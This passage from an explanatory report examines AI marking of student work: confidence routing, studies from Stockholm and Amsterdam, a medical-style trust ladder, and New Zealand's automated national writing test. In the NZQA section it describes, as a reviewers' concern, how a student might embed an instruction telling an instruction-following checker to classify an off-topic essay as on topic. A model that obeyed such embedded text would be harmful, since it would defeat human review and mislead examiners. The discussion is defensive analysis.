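| Looser threshold | 200 | 800 | 13 h 20 min | 20 |
| The model marks everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 209 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one adds 85 accepted answers, of which about 14 are marked wrongly. That is an error rate of roughly 17%, not much better than the model's 21% on all the answers. The error rate across all accepted answers still looks acceptable, at one in ten, because the safest answers bring the average down. A department that looks only at this average will tend to set the threshold too low.

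Real markers make mistakes too. If people mismarked 5% of answers, marking everything themselves would produce 50 wrong marks. The strict threshold would also produce about 50, six from the model and 44 from people, while the looser one would produce about 60. The strict threshold would therefore save a small amount of time, almost two hours, without reducing accuracy. In the March comparison, the highest coverage at a 5% error rate was 19.5%, achieved by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which would save a little over three hours.

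These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds with the correct marks in front of them, whereas a teacher has to choose in advance. Her estimate of the error rate will also be rough. If she marks all 1,000 answers from last year and finds six errors among the 115 that the model would have accepted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With 200 marked answers, she would have only about 23 accepted ones to judge by. Marking those 200 would take as much time as the looser threshold saves, so she should take them from the pile that needs marking anyway.

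### Learning from the corrections

A system built at Stockholm University also uses the teacher's marks on doubtful answers to retrain the model (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026, *CHiL(L)Grader*). The model, a small one called Qwen-2.5-7B, was first fine-tuned on past answers with their marks, and its confidence was adjusted by temperature scaling. When a new exam arrives, the system accepts the marks the model gave with high confidence and sends the other answers to a teacher. It then fine-tunes the model again on the teacher's marks, mixed with similar answers from earlier exams, and recalculates the temperature before the next batch.

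The older answers stop the model from losing what it has already learned. When the team left them out in a trial with another model, QWK fell from 0.863 on one batch to 0.025 on the next.

Raikote and colleagues report that the system scored 35% to 65% of answers with a QWK of at least 0.80 across three collections. Their detailed results are less uniform:

| Answers | Share accepted | QWK of accepted marks | QWK of the model's marks on the rest |
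|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining exams | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| School science, best batch | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| School science, last batch | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

The system reached 0.80 on the data mining exams and, with the higher threshold, on the engineering answers. It never reached 0.80 on school science, where every test question was new to the model. Still, the accepted marks agreed better with human marks than the rejected ones did in every row, so routing found the weaker marks. On the data mining exams, 81% of the answers sent to a teacher had incorrect marks, which is a good use of a teacher's time.

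The figure of 0.882 comes from only 46 accepted answers. The marks for five of those were still off by more than one, on scales of up to ten marks.

Evidence that the model learned from its corrections is weaker. Raikote and colleagues credit one round of correction with raising the QWK of accepted data mining marks from 0.458 to 0.882. But the software had accepted 97.7% of the 130 answers in the batch that supplied the corrections, leaving only three to correct. Across all answers to familiar questions, QWK rose only from 0.705 to 0.719 after the update, and exact agreement fell from 42% to 30%. Much of the improvement in accepted marks probably came from accepting fewer answers. The researchers also used marks that people had already given, so no teacher took part. A tired teacher who can see the model's suggestion might supply worse corrections.

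### Whether a consistent model still needs checking

The University of Amsterdam preprint of *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that large reasoning models such as GPT-5, which work through a problem before answering, might remove the need for human oversight of grading entirely. The journal version of March 2026 keeps this suggestion in its abstract.

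The study used 46 students' answers to 130 questions in a programming course for psychologists. Up to four of the researchers marked each answer, and their most common mark served as the reference. Three small models then each scored every answer 20 times. A model's confidence in a score was the share of runs that gave the most common score, and the software flagged scores whose confidence fell below a threshold. To simulate a review, the team replaced flagged scores with marks that one of the human graders had given.

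On the first assignment, manual marking took the graders 186 to 399 minutes. With the three models' scores combined, they would have needed only 22 to 68 minutes to mark the flagged answers. But the researchers had tuned the thresholds on that assignment. When they fixed the threshold at 0.7 for the other four assignments, the time saved fell to between 26% and 58%.

The suggestion about oversight comes from a later analysis of those four assignments. GPT-5 and two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, scored each answer seven times. The team calculated course grades on the Dutch ten-point scale and checked whether they fell within the range of the human graders' results.

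| Method | Course grades within the human range | Largest gap from the range | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 74% | 0.5 | All |
| GPT-5, most common of seven scores | 78% | 0.6 | All |
| GPT-5, with review of flagged answers | 87% | 0.5 | About 93% |
| Three models, with review of flagged answers | 96% | 0.3 | About 40% |

These are good results for GPT-5, and they support much less human marking in a course like this one, but not removing people altogether. Without review, ten of the 46 students would have received a course grade outside the human range. Most of the gaps were small, but a small gap matters to a student near the pass mark. The range is also a generous test, because it runs from the harshest grader to the most lenient and so widens when graders disagree.

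Course grades also hide errors, because they combine 83 questions and a mark that is too high on one can cancel a mark that is too low on another. Errors have less chance to cancel in a short exam. On one assignment with only eight questions, the three small models without review put one student's grade 3.2 points below the human range, although the median gap was 0.3.

Few of GPT-5's scores were flagged for review because its repeated scores were very consistent, even where they differed from the human graders' scores. Its low flagging rate is therefore poor evidence that oversight is unnecessary. Adding the weaker models exposed more of its errors because their scores often differed from GPT-5's, but people then had to mark far more answers.

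People had also done important checking before the experiment began. In earlier work, a model had often penalised students who wrote that "you cannot divide by 0", because the rubric required them to mention division by zero explicitly. The researchers noticed this and rewrote the rubric, which would not have happened in a course with no human oversight. The share of wrong scores on that question then fell from 45% to 14%.

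Models newer than GPT-5 may make so few errors on short programming answers that routine review finds almost none. A department could test this by having people mark a random sample of the answers whose scores the software accepts, without seeing those scores. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer science exams, supports continuing these checks. It describes marks collapsing to unduly low levels, which researchers would miss if they tested only one prompt, and it treats human oversight of consequential grades as a requirement.

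### How confident errors escape

Suppose a model marks the bond question from earlier, and a student writes "you don't get any extra" instead of saying that the payment is fixed. If the model reads the rubric too literally, it will probably do so on every run. If it withholds the mark all five times, the software calculates a confidence of 1.0 and releases the wrong mark. A misprinted answer key has the same effect, since the physics study at Durham found that models mostly follow a faulty key.

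Scoring the same work repeatedly reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate. Word probabilities can also fail to reveal errors. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how models judge search results rather than students' work, every model's average confidence was above 95% on both its wrong and its right yes-or-no judgements.

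Lowering T or raising the threshold won't help if wrong marks have the same confidence as right ones. The most dependable way to find the errors is then to mark a random sample of the accepted answers by hand. If 5% of accepted marks are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors. In the 1,000-answer example, that sample is more than half of the 115 accepted answers, and checking it would use up one of the two hours that routing saved. In a national exam with 100,000 answers, the same sample would take up almost none of the time saved, so confidence routing suits large exams much better than single classes.

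Confident errors could also affect some students more than others. Korthals and colleagues found that models scored some students' answers more accurately than others'. They saw no obvious pattern in whose work the software flagged, but they called for research on whether the language or style of an answer affects flagging.

### Setting the threshold again

A threshold summarises how one model performed on one set of questions and students, so it can quickly become misleading when these change. Suppose that, above a threshold of 0.9, a model misgrades 5% of answers to recall questions and 20% of answers to explanation questions. If nine in ten accepted answers are to recall questions, the overall error rate is 6.5%. If next year's exam has more explanation questions and the accepted answers are split evenly, the error rate rises to 12.5%. A teacher whose trust was calibrated last year would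 now trust the system too much, although the model, the threshold and the coverage could all be the same.

Changes of this kind appear in real data. The fixed threshold of 0.7 in Amsterdam was too lenient for the individual models on later assignments and let through many confident errors. In the Stockholm study, the best value of T was 0.337 for data mining, 1.170 for school science and 1.816 for engineering. Values below 1 raise confidence and values above 1 lower it, so a correction that suited engineering would have made confidence less accurate for data mining. Even with recalibration after each batch, the QWK of accepted school science marks dropped from 0.764 to 0.410 before recovering.

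The model can change as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading to a newer version from the same family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and the researchers lost access to one version partway through the study. The paper recommends keeping to one version where possible and regularly rescoring the same set of human-marked essays. A set of 20 detected four of the five shifts the researchers had found. Rescoring the same essays can't reveal a change in the students or the questions. To find that, someone has to mark a sample of the new answers and compare the model's scores with those marks before releasing any scores.

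## A ladder of trust borrowed from medical training

A department that uses a confidence threshold to choose which answers a person reads must still decide how closely to supervise the model, and what evidence would justify supervising it less. Hospitals face a similar problem with trainee doctors, who must one day treat patients alone and can learn to do so only by treating patients. Medical educators have developed an unusually explicit way of making these decisions about trainees, and some want to use it for AI as well.

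They make the decision separately for each *entrustable professional activity* (EPA), a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over completely to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) gives managing patients with cataract as an example. Taking a temperature and recording it without a double check is a very small EPA for a student nurse. Work that a supervisor always checks before anyone acts on it may be an excellent exercise, but it isn't an EPA. By this standard, a lecturer who re-marks everything a model scores has not yet entrusted the scoring to it.

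A full description of an EPA has eight parts:

1. A title
2. A specification of what the activity includes, and its limitations
3. The risks if the trainee fails
4. The most relevant areas of competence
5. The knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience required
6. The sources of evidence about the trainee's progress
7. The level of supervision expected at each stage of training
8. An expiry date, after which the permission lapses if the trainee hasn't practised

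The section on risks was added later. Supervisors with a struggling trainee tend to think about what a bad assessment would do to the trainee, and ten Cate and Taylor wanted them to think about future patients too. The expiry date is there because skills fade. Directors of surgical training, for example, notice that trainees' skills have declined markedly after a year or more of research.

### From watching to supervising

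At level 1, a trainee may only watch. At level 2, she does the work with a supervisor in the room, and at level 3, the supervisor is elsewhere but can come quickly. At level 4, she works unsupervised, and at level 5, she supervises more junior trainees. A trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another.

A supervisor who tells a trainee to admit tonight's patient is deciding about one case, but telling her she may always see such patients on her own is closer to issuing a licence and needs evidence from several sources. Supervisors watch the trainee, review the results of her work and discuss it with her, including what she would do if something unexpected happened. For most of the smaller activities in its clerkships, the medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory discussions and two satisfactory observations.

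Such numbers can be badly wrong. The customary minimum for colonoscopy is 140 supervised procedures, but in one study cited by ten Cate and Taylor, it took 500 before every trainee succeeded 90% of the time. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore treat the numbers as guidelines and leave the decision to a committee of experts.

### Three qualities to test in a tool

In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues (2025) proposed using the same approach for AI tools in the education of health professionals. They would assess a tool for a particular task, such as screening applications to medical school, then decide how much supervision it needs. The assessment covers ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). These qualities come from a 1995 model of trust by Mayer,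 Davis and Schoorman.

A marking tool's ability is tested by comparing its marks with blind human marks on the same kind of question. Results on a related task are a poor substitute. *Navigating the digital transformation of healthcare learning through generative AI*, a journal editorial, describes a study in which three models and three experts reviewed 85 multiple-choice questions. Claude and Gemini agreed almost perfectly with the experts about objective flaws such as negatively worded questions, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.90. Kappa was only about 0.42 for the level of thinking that a question required.

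To test integrity, a lecturer could check whether the model's explanations match its scores and refer to words the student actually wrote. She could also plant a mistake in the answer key and see whether the output mentions it. The supplier's conduct also matters, especially whether it discloses which version of the model is running.

Benevolence is harder to test. A department could check whether students who write in a second language lose more marks than others for equally good answers, and whether the supplier uses students' work for its own purposes. Benevolence and integrity can also conflict. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose software favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who oppose such discrimination might consider the system benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity.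 Students might feel the same about a model that gives their class an extra mark.

### Scoring short answers in first-year anatomy quizzes

Suppose 150 students type answers to ten anatomy questions every week. For one question, they must name the nerve most at risk when a patient breaks the neck of the fibula, a bone in the lower leg, and the movement the patient may lose. The correct answers are the common peroneal nerve, also called the common fibular nerve, and lifting the foot. The perineal nerve, whose name differs from "peroneal" by one letter, is in the pelvis.

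The description might look like this. Its title uses an "-ing" verb and a plural, as ten Cate and Taylor advise, because the permission covers many future quizzes.

| Part | Description |
|---|---|
| Title | Scoring short answers in first-year anatomy quizzes |
| Specification and limitations | Typed answers of up to 40 words, worth one or two marks, with a key that an anatomist has approved. Excludes handwriting, diagrams, final exams, pass decisions and appeals |
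| Risks of failure | A student learns the wrong name, loses a mark for a correct synonym or misses out on extra teaching. A mistake in the key affects the whole class |
| Areas of competence | Anatomical vocabulary, understanding of clumsy English, consistent use of the key |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Accepts "fibular" for "peroneal" but not "perineal". Flags answers that the key doesn't cover. Has scored old quizzes on every region of the body |
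| Sources of evidence | Blind marks from lecturers, repeated scoring, planted mistakes, students' queries |
| Expected level | Level 1 before term, level 2 for three quizzes, level 3 for the next ten, then level 4 for practice quizzes only |
| Expiry | The end of the academic year, or any change to the model or prompt |

The levels also need adapting for a model, since it learns nothing by watching. The thresholds below are examples, and a department would have to choose its own. A score counts as wrong if it differs from the mark two lecturers agree on.

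| Level | What happens | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model scores old quizzes, and nobody uses the scores | At most 8 wrong scores in 300 answers, spread over at least 30 questions |
| 2 | A lecturer marks every answer before seeing the model's score | Over three quizzes, at most 3% wrong overall and 10% on any question, with similar rates for second-language writers and explanations that match the scores |
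| 3 | The software releases most scores. A lecturer marks the flagged answers and a random 60 of the others | At most 6 wrong scores in the 600 answers sampled over ten quizzes |
| 4 | The software releases every score. A lecturer samples 60 a month and answers queries | A separate description for level 5 |
| 5 | The model's scores help to check new human markers | None |

If the model gets no more than 8 of 300 answers wrong, the department can be about 95% sure that its error rate on similar answers is below 5%. With no more than 6 wrong in 600, it can be about as sure that the rate is below 2%. A model with a true error rate of 3% would fail the 300-answer test more than half the time. These limits are optimistic because they treat every answer as independent. If the model rejects "fibular", it will probably reject it for every student who writes it. The department therefore has to count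 questions as well as answers, just as ten Cate and Taylor want assessments of a trainee to cover a representative range of patients.

One lecturer spending 15 seconds on each answer needs just over six hours to mark a quiz. Level 2 saves none of this time, because its only purpose is to produce evidence. It depends on a supervisor who can recognise mistakes. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from language models, so a department shouldn't assume that a senior student can do the checking.

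Level 5 fits a model least well, because a model need not climb the levels in the same order as a doctor. In medicine, a trainee reaches level 5 after being trusted to do the same work unsupervised, which is level 4. The Zurich grading platform already uses a model's hidden scores to flag odd human marks, even though the model has no authority to award marks itself. This is safer than level 4 because a person looks at each flagged mark.

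### Moving back down

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents, has different rules for moving up and down. Moving up requires evidence of competence in a particular skill and a recorded human authorisation. The system moves a skill down automatically when quality drops, without waiting for anyone to act. The anatomy department could adopt similar rules:

- If the supplier changes the model, or a lecturer changes the prompt, the model returns to level 1.
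- If four or more of the 60 sampled scores are wrong, it drops one level.
- If a lecturer finds a mistake in the key, the software withholds scores for that question, and the lecturer corrects the key and checks the new scores.
- If students start submitting photographs of handwriting, people mark those answers, because the description doesn't cover them.

The limit of four would demote a model with a 2% error rate by chance after about 3% of quizzes, and would demote one with a 10% error rate after about 86%. But a drop from level 3 to level 2 means someone has to mark 1,500 answers that week, which takes six hours. If nobody has the time, the department will be tempted to ignore the rule.

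### When the model changes overnight

A doctor who was competent on Monday is almost certainly competent on Tuesday, so a supervisor can still rely on last month's observations. But if the supplier replaces the model the night before the ninth quiz, the anatomy department only has a record of the old model's accurate scores. The new model might make fewer mistakes overall but reject "fibular", which the old one accepted.

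The lecturers' marks are still useful, however, because the department can have the new model score the same 300 answers that evening and compare its scores with theirs, which takes almost no staff time. A trainee, by contrast, can't treat last year's patients again. The department should keep some of those answers out of any work on the prompt, or the test will overstate the model's accuracy. A good result would justify a return to level 2 for new questions, and the count towards level 4 would start again. With two or three updates a year, the model might never reach level 4. Keeping to a fixed version would help for as long as the supplier offers it.

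The expiry date also has a different purpose, because a model doesn't lose skill when it goes unused. An update in the middle of term matters more than a summer without quizzes. A fixed date is still a useful backstop, in case the supplier updates the model without announcing it or the lecturers start teaching new terms. *SCALES-AI*, a similar proposal for emergency medicine education, calls for a new evaluation whenever the model, prompt, reference material or guidelines change, or when performance drifts.

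Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, acknowledge that the comparison with trainees has limits. They write that an AI system does not learn from a supervisor's correction and may get worse without warning after an update. They therefore want schools to record the model, settings and prompts, and to repeat local validation. The Stockholm system, however, did retrain its model on teachers' corrections. Under the anatomy rules, each retraining would return the system to level 1 because the model had changed.

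### Asking for help and answering for mistakes

Level 3 works for doctors because a good trainee calls for help. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, say that this is why humility, which includes knowing one's limits, has a key role in a supervisor's trust. A model's closest equivalent is its confidence score, a weak substitute because wrong marks often come with high confidence. A lecturer who waited for the software to flag problems would miss many of them, so level 3 of the anatomy ladder also includes a random sample.

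Unlike a trainee, a model also isn't morally accountable for what happens. In a partial reply quoted in *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues say that the decision depends on the tool, the user's accountability, and the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users. Educators must also ask whether they trust themselves to use AI judiciously. This makes people responsible, but it doesn't settle how a lecturer and a supplier should share the blame for a wrong mark.

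Patil and colleagues go further by requiring a named owner for every use of AI and ruling out some uses altogether. Their six levels, numbered 0 to 5, rank tasks by the harm an unsupervised error would do, so a tool can't move up by being accurate. Unreviewed grading is at level 0, meaning it can't be delegated at present. An anatomy quiz that counted towards a grade would therefore have to stay at level 2 of the anatomy ladder, because level 3 releases most scores unread. This limit seems too strict for a quiz worth 1% of a course if students can easily query their marks, though it is reasonable for a final exam.

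The dispute about benevolence is partly about words. According to *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, a review of AI in medicine, an AI tool can be reliable but not trustworthy, because trust requires good intentions. On this view, trusting AI means trusting the people who design and use it. Ten Cate and colleagues strengthen the objection in the 2024 chapter on trust, where they argue that benevolence is what distinguishes trusting someone from betting on them.

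Singh and Mayer, one of whom helped create the 1995 model, accept that it is hard to attribute benevolence to a tool alone, so they would judge the tool together with the organisation that uses it. The 2025 proposal instead defines benevolence as alignment with ethical principles. This definition is easier to test, but it leaves out the good intentions that were supposed to distinguish trust from a bet. An anatomy department can accept that omission because it would be making a well-researched bet on the model while trusting the supplier, who promises not to reuse students' answers, and the lecturer, who promises to read students' queries.

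### Still a proposal

The idea is appealing. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a senior cardiologist first wanted proof that AI worked with local patients, an attitude the researchers compare to professional probation. New Zealand introduced automated scoring into its national writing test in stages between 2024 and 2026. But there appears to be no published trial of the 2025 proposal or of SCALES-AI, which its developers refined in three workshops.

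A trial could begin by giving several lecturers the same evidence about a marking tool and asking each to choose a level on the ladder. SCALES-AI includes a form for recording such independent ratings. If the lecturers chose very different levels, the ladder would add little to their own judgement. If they agreed, the trial could then compare departments that used the ladder with departments that didn't, counting the wrong marks each released and the hours each spent checking.

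## New Zealand's national writing test, 2024 to 2026

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), which runs the country's school exams, handed over the scoring of a national writing test in stages, though it had no formal ladder of the kind proposed for medical education. Students must pass this test, along with tests of reading and numeracy, to gain the main school qualification, the National Certificate of Educational Achievement. Most first sit it in Year 10, at about 14 or 15, and it runs each May and September. The stakes rise as students get older. At the end of 2025, 15% of Year 12 students and 9% of those in Year 13, the final year, had still not met the full literacy and numeracy requirement, according to the Otago Daily Times' *New school report revealed* (2026).

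Each student writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. A marker gives each piece 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria: accuracy (spelling, punctuation and grammar), content, language (wording that suits the purpose and audience) and structure. The maximum is 16 points for a piece and 32 for a student's whole script. A cut score separates "Achieved" from "Not Achieved".

### From a pilot to live marking

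NZQA wanted to release results sooner. Marking the writing test took nine weeks, which left students who had failed little time to prepare for the next round. After a small trial, an outside supplier's software scored about 36,000 writing assessments from September 2024. People also marked these assessments as usual, and students received the human marks, so the software's mistakes could not affect them. An NZQA official told the education correspondent John Gerritsen that live use would follow in May 2025 if this trial succeeded.

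Software and people agreed on about 80% of results. In a March 2025 email, which NZQA later released under freedom of information law, its chief executive, Grant Klinkum, compared this with agreement between people in other assessments. People agreed 87% of the time when supervisors checked the marking of end-of-year exams, 83% when students asked for a mark to be reconsidered, and 75% when outside moderators reviewed schools' own marking. The comparison is loose because the three rates between people did not come from the writing test.

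Klinkum also estimated how much human re-marking would help if 50,000 students sat the test. With 80% agreement, human markers would disagree with 10,000 of the software's results. Human marks would replace the software's, so re-marking the 5,000 scripts closest to the cut score would raise agreement to 83%, and re-marking the closest 20,000 would raise it to 93%. Re-marking 20,000 scripts chosen at random would resolve only 40% of the disagreements and raise agreement to 88%. Re-marking the closest 20,000 would still leave about 3,500 students with a result that a human marker would not have given, though in some of those cases the human marker would have been wrong.

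More than 55,000 students sat the test in May 2025. NZQA hired 43 experienced markers, who marked the work of 20,128 students (over 36%) without seeing the software's scores. They concentrated on scripts within 1.5 points of the cut score. They also marked every script that the software had scored with low confidence, for example because the writing was very short or repetitive. If either of a student's two pieces met these criteria, they marked both. Where the scores differed, the student received the human mark. Results came out 3.5 weeks earlier than the year before.

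NZQA had meanwhile built a model of its own, which took over a year later.

| Test | Model that produced the results | What people marked |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | None (the supplier's model ran as a pilot) | Every script |
| May 2025 | The supplier's | Over 36% of scripts |
| September 2025 | The supplier's, with NZQA's own model as a quality check | Scripts chosen by risk |
| May 2026 | NZQA's own | About 30% of scripts |

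Published accounts differ on which model NZQA used in May 2025. According to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), a technical review by an outside company, NZQA used its own model in "pilot assessments" that month. But the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER), which NZQA commissioned to check its model's marks, reports that a commercial model did the live scoring in both 2025 rounds (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026, *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*). This fits a letter in which NZQA (2025) described engaging an outside vendor for May, and NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, which dates the first trial of the in-house model to September 2025 and its first live use to May 2026. The most likely explanation is that NZQA ran its own model on the May 2025 scripts for comparison, and ClearPoint analysed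 those scores.

Confusing the two models would make the early live marking look better than it was. In May 2025, the supplier's model matched human scores exactly 64.9% of the time, while NZQA's model matched them 79.7% of the time on human-marked scripts from the same round. NZQA's model was probably better, but these figures may overstate the difference. Dong and colleagues counted scores of 0 and 1 as the same. ClearPoint also gives 38,689 as both the number of May responses in its comparison and the volume of training data, so reviewers may have tested the model on some of the scripts it was trained on. The May 2026 results don't have this overlap, because the model scored those scripts before anyone had marked them.

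NZQA tried its model on old scripts and then used it as a quality check before any student's result depended on it. However, NZQA retrains the model between rounds, so the version that went live in May 2026 differed from the one it had tried out in September. The invented anatomy department would have returned a retrained model to the lowest level of trust under its rules.

### How the software works

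The scoring model is DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft language model that analyses text but doesn't hold conversations. NZQA fine-tuned it on past responses marked by humans. It scores each of the four elements to two decimal places, such as 2.84 for language, and reviewers round these scores to compare them with human marks. Separate versions score the shorter and longer pieces.

A student can't raise the score by typing "give this essay full marks", a trick known as prompt injection, because the scoring model does not follow instructions. NZQA gave a similar reason in 2025 for saying that prompt injection did not affect the supplier's model. But the in-house system also uses a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which does follow instructions. It checks whether each response is on topic and whether it suggests that someone may be at risk of harm. People then read the responses it flags.

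Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, recommend caution about this check, although they think students are unlikely to know how it works. A student who wrote about the wrong subject might add an instruction to classify the essay as on topic, and no human marker would then see the essay unless it was chosen for another reason. Dong and Darr are also unsure whether the check would catch a student who had only copied out the question or the marking criteria.

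ClearPoint reports that the off-topic check had 100% precision in an earlier test on 1,000 responses, so every response it flagged was off topic. Precision does not measure how many off-topic responses the check missed, so a check that correctly flagged one response and missed fifty others would also have 100% precision.

### Choosing scripts by risk

For the May 2026 test, NZQA sent three groups of scripts to people for blind marking.

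| Group | Scripts | Reason for marking them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for low confidence or safety | About 5,500 | The score may be unreliable, or the student may need help |
| Scored 1 or 4 by the model | Up to 1,000 | These scores are uncommon, so the model has had fewer examples to learn from |
| Near the cut score | About 10,000 | A small error could change the result |

A threshold based only on confidence would miss many scripts in the last group. The model might assign a score that is one point too low with fairly high confidence. That mistake would hardly matter for a student with 30 points out of 32, but a student at the cut score could have to sit the test again because of it.

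The May 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of this risk. On average, the model's total for a piece was 0.29 points below the human total, or almost 0.6 points over two pieces. The typical error on a piece was 1.2 points. If errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated between a student's two pieces, a student whom the model places one point below the cut score has about a 40% chance of passing with a human marker. A student one point above it has about a 17% chance of failing. At three points below or above, these chances fall to about 7% and 2%. Errors on the two pieces are probably related, which would raise all of these figures. Because the model tends to mark low, people should re-mark a wider range of scores below the cut score than above it.

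In September 2025, 1,360 of the flagged responses (about a quarter) were empty, so people spent time on scripts that needed no judgement. Dong and Darr suggest using software to identify empty responses before marking starts, which would leave people more time for other scripts.

### How closely the scores matched

Dong and Darr compared the model's scores with blind human marks on 32,406 pieces of writing from May 2026. The two matched exactly on 79.6% of element scores and were within one point on 99.8%. The average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.763.

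As with the psychology essays, a useful baseline is a marker who gives every piece the same marks without reading it. The table shows how often such a marker would have matched the human marks in the review by giving 2 for accuracy and 3 for everything else.

| Element | Model's exact agreement | Same score for every piece | Model's QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 54% | 0.67 |
| Content | 83% | 74% | 0.79 |
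| Language | 84% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Structure | 82% | 74% | 0.79 |
| All four | 80% | 70% | 0.76 |

The marker who read nothing would also be within one point 95% of the time. NZQA's target for the 2024 pilot was to have more than 90% of scores within one point, so a useless model could have met it. QWK is much more informative because a marker who always gave the same scores would have a QWK of zero.

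When Dong and Darr added up the four element scores, the model's total for a piece matched the human total only 40.1% of the time. Agreement on a total can be low even when agreement on each element is high. Four scores that each match 80% of the time would all match about 41% of the time if their errors were unrelated (0.8⁴). The totals were within one point on 84.5% of pieces, and their QWK was 0.872, higher than for single elements. The model therefore ranked students much as people did but often differed by a point, which matters mainly near the cut score.

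The model did worst on accuracy, although spelling and grammar have clearer rules than the quality of ideas. It mostly had trouble distinguishing a 2 from a 3. People gave 11,955 pieces a 3 for accuracy, and the model gave 41% of those a 2. It often erred in the opposite direction on the other elements, giving a 3 almost half the time when people gave a 2 for content, language or structure. These errors partly cancel out in the total. Human markers may also disagree with each other more about accuracy than about the other elements, but this can't be checked because only one person marked each piece.

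The model also failed to separate the elements as people do. Human scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.63, while the model's rounded scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so it was close to giving one score three times. A student with good ideas in a confusing order should get a high mark for content and a low one for structure, but the model would tend to give similar marks for both. This may do little harm to the total, but the element scores could mislead a teacher who used them to decide what the student should practise before the next test.

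In their February review, Dong and colleagues wrote that the model agreed with people more closely than two human markers typically agree with each other, citing an average QWK of about 0.6 for human pairs. That average came from published research and from 3,821 double-marked essays in a trial of another writing test. The comparison is weak because QWK depends heavily on the range of scores. For NZQA's model on the May 2025 scripts, ClearPoint calculated a QWK of 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the element, while Dong and colleagues got an average of 0.717. Dong and colleagues had left out empty responses and merged scores of 0 and 1, which probably explains much of the difference.

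### Results for different groups of students

In May 2026, the model's agreement with human scores was similar for most of the groups in the review. The two scores were identical 80.7% of the time for Māori students and 79.1% for other students. The rate was 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. It was 80.1% for both girls and boys, though gender was unknown for 47% of responses.

The corresponding figures for socioeconomic groups seem to be from the wrong test. Dong and Darr list agreement of 70.4% for students at schools facing more socioeconomic barriers, 73.5% for a middle group and 72.6% for those at schools facing fewer. These groups supposedly made up 87% of the responses, so the overall rate could not have been 79.6%. The figures fit September 2025, when the overall rate was 72.7%.

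A model can agree with people equally often for two groups and still give one group lower marks than people would, so the average scores matter too. The model largely reproduced differences already present in human marks, as Dong and Darr conclude, but it also widened them slightly. Pacific students scored 0.10 points per element below other students when people marked and 0.13 below when the model did. The gap between schools with the fewest and most barriers grew from 0.20 to 0.23. Both gaps widened on all four writing tasks.

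Over a whole script, the extra difference is less than 0.3 points out of 32. This would rarely change a result, and when it did, the script would usually be close enough to the cut score for a person to mark it. Human marking near the cut score therefore also limits the effect of any bias in the model, which is a reason to be careful about reducing the amount of human marking.

### The scripts nobody read

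Roughly 38,500 scripts from May 2026 received no human mark. Dong and Darr warn against treating their figures as estimates for the whole test, because NZQA chose the marked scripts for being difficult or close to the cut score. The unread scripts were probably easier to score, so overall agreement may be higher than 79.6%. But the model's scores and flags largely determined which scripts people read. If it confidently gave a good script a very low score, nobody would have noticed unless that script was in the sample of extreme scores.

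Large errors were rare among the marked scripts. About 254 of 129,624 element scores differed from the human score by two points or more, and 19 differed by three or four. Dong and Darr passed three unusual cases to NZQA for investigation. They also suggest looking into large errors that the software had not flagged, since these are most likely to go unnoticed in the scripts nobody reads.

Their most useful recommendation is to have people mark 500 to 1,000 scripts chosen at random. If the model and a human marker would reach different pass-or-fail decisions on 5% of all scripts, a random sample of 500 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about 1.4. A sample of 1,000 might include only 180 Pacific students, and the margin for them would be about three points, so NZQA would need extra scripts from smaller groups to check fairness.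 A sample of 1,000 is still only about 6% of the number of scripts people marked in May 2026. If two people marked each one, NZQA would have its first human benchmark from this test.

A random sample would also show whether the model is improving. Exact agreement for NZQA's model rose from 72.7% in September 2025 to 79.6% in May 2026. Dong and Darr think this is consistent with a benefit from retraining, but the questions, students and choice of scripts had all changed. Average QWK rose only from 0.762 to 0.763.

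### What was missing before launch

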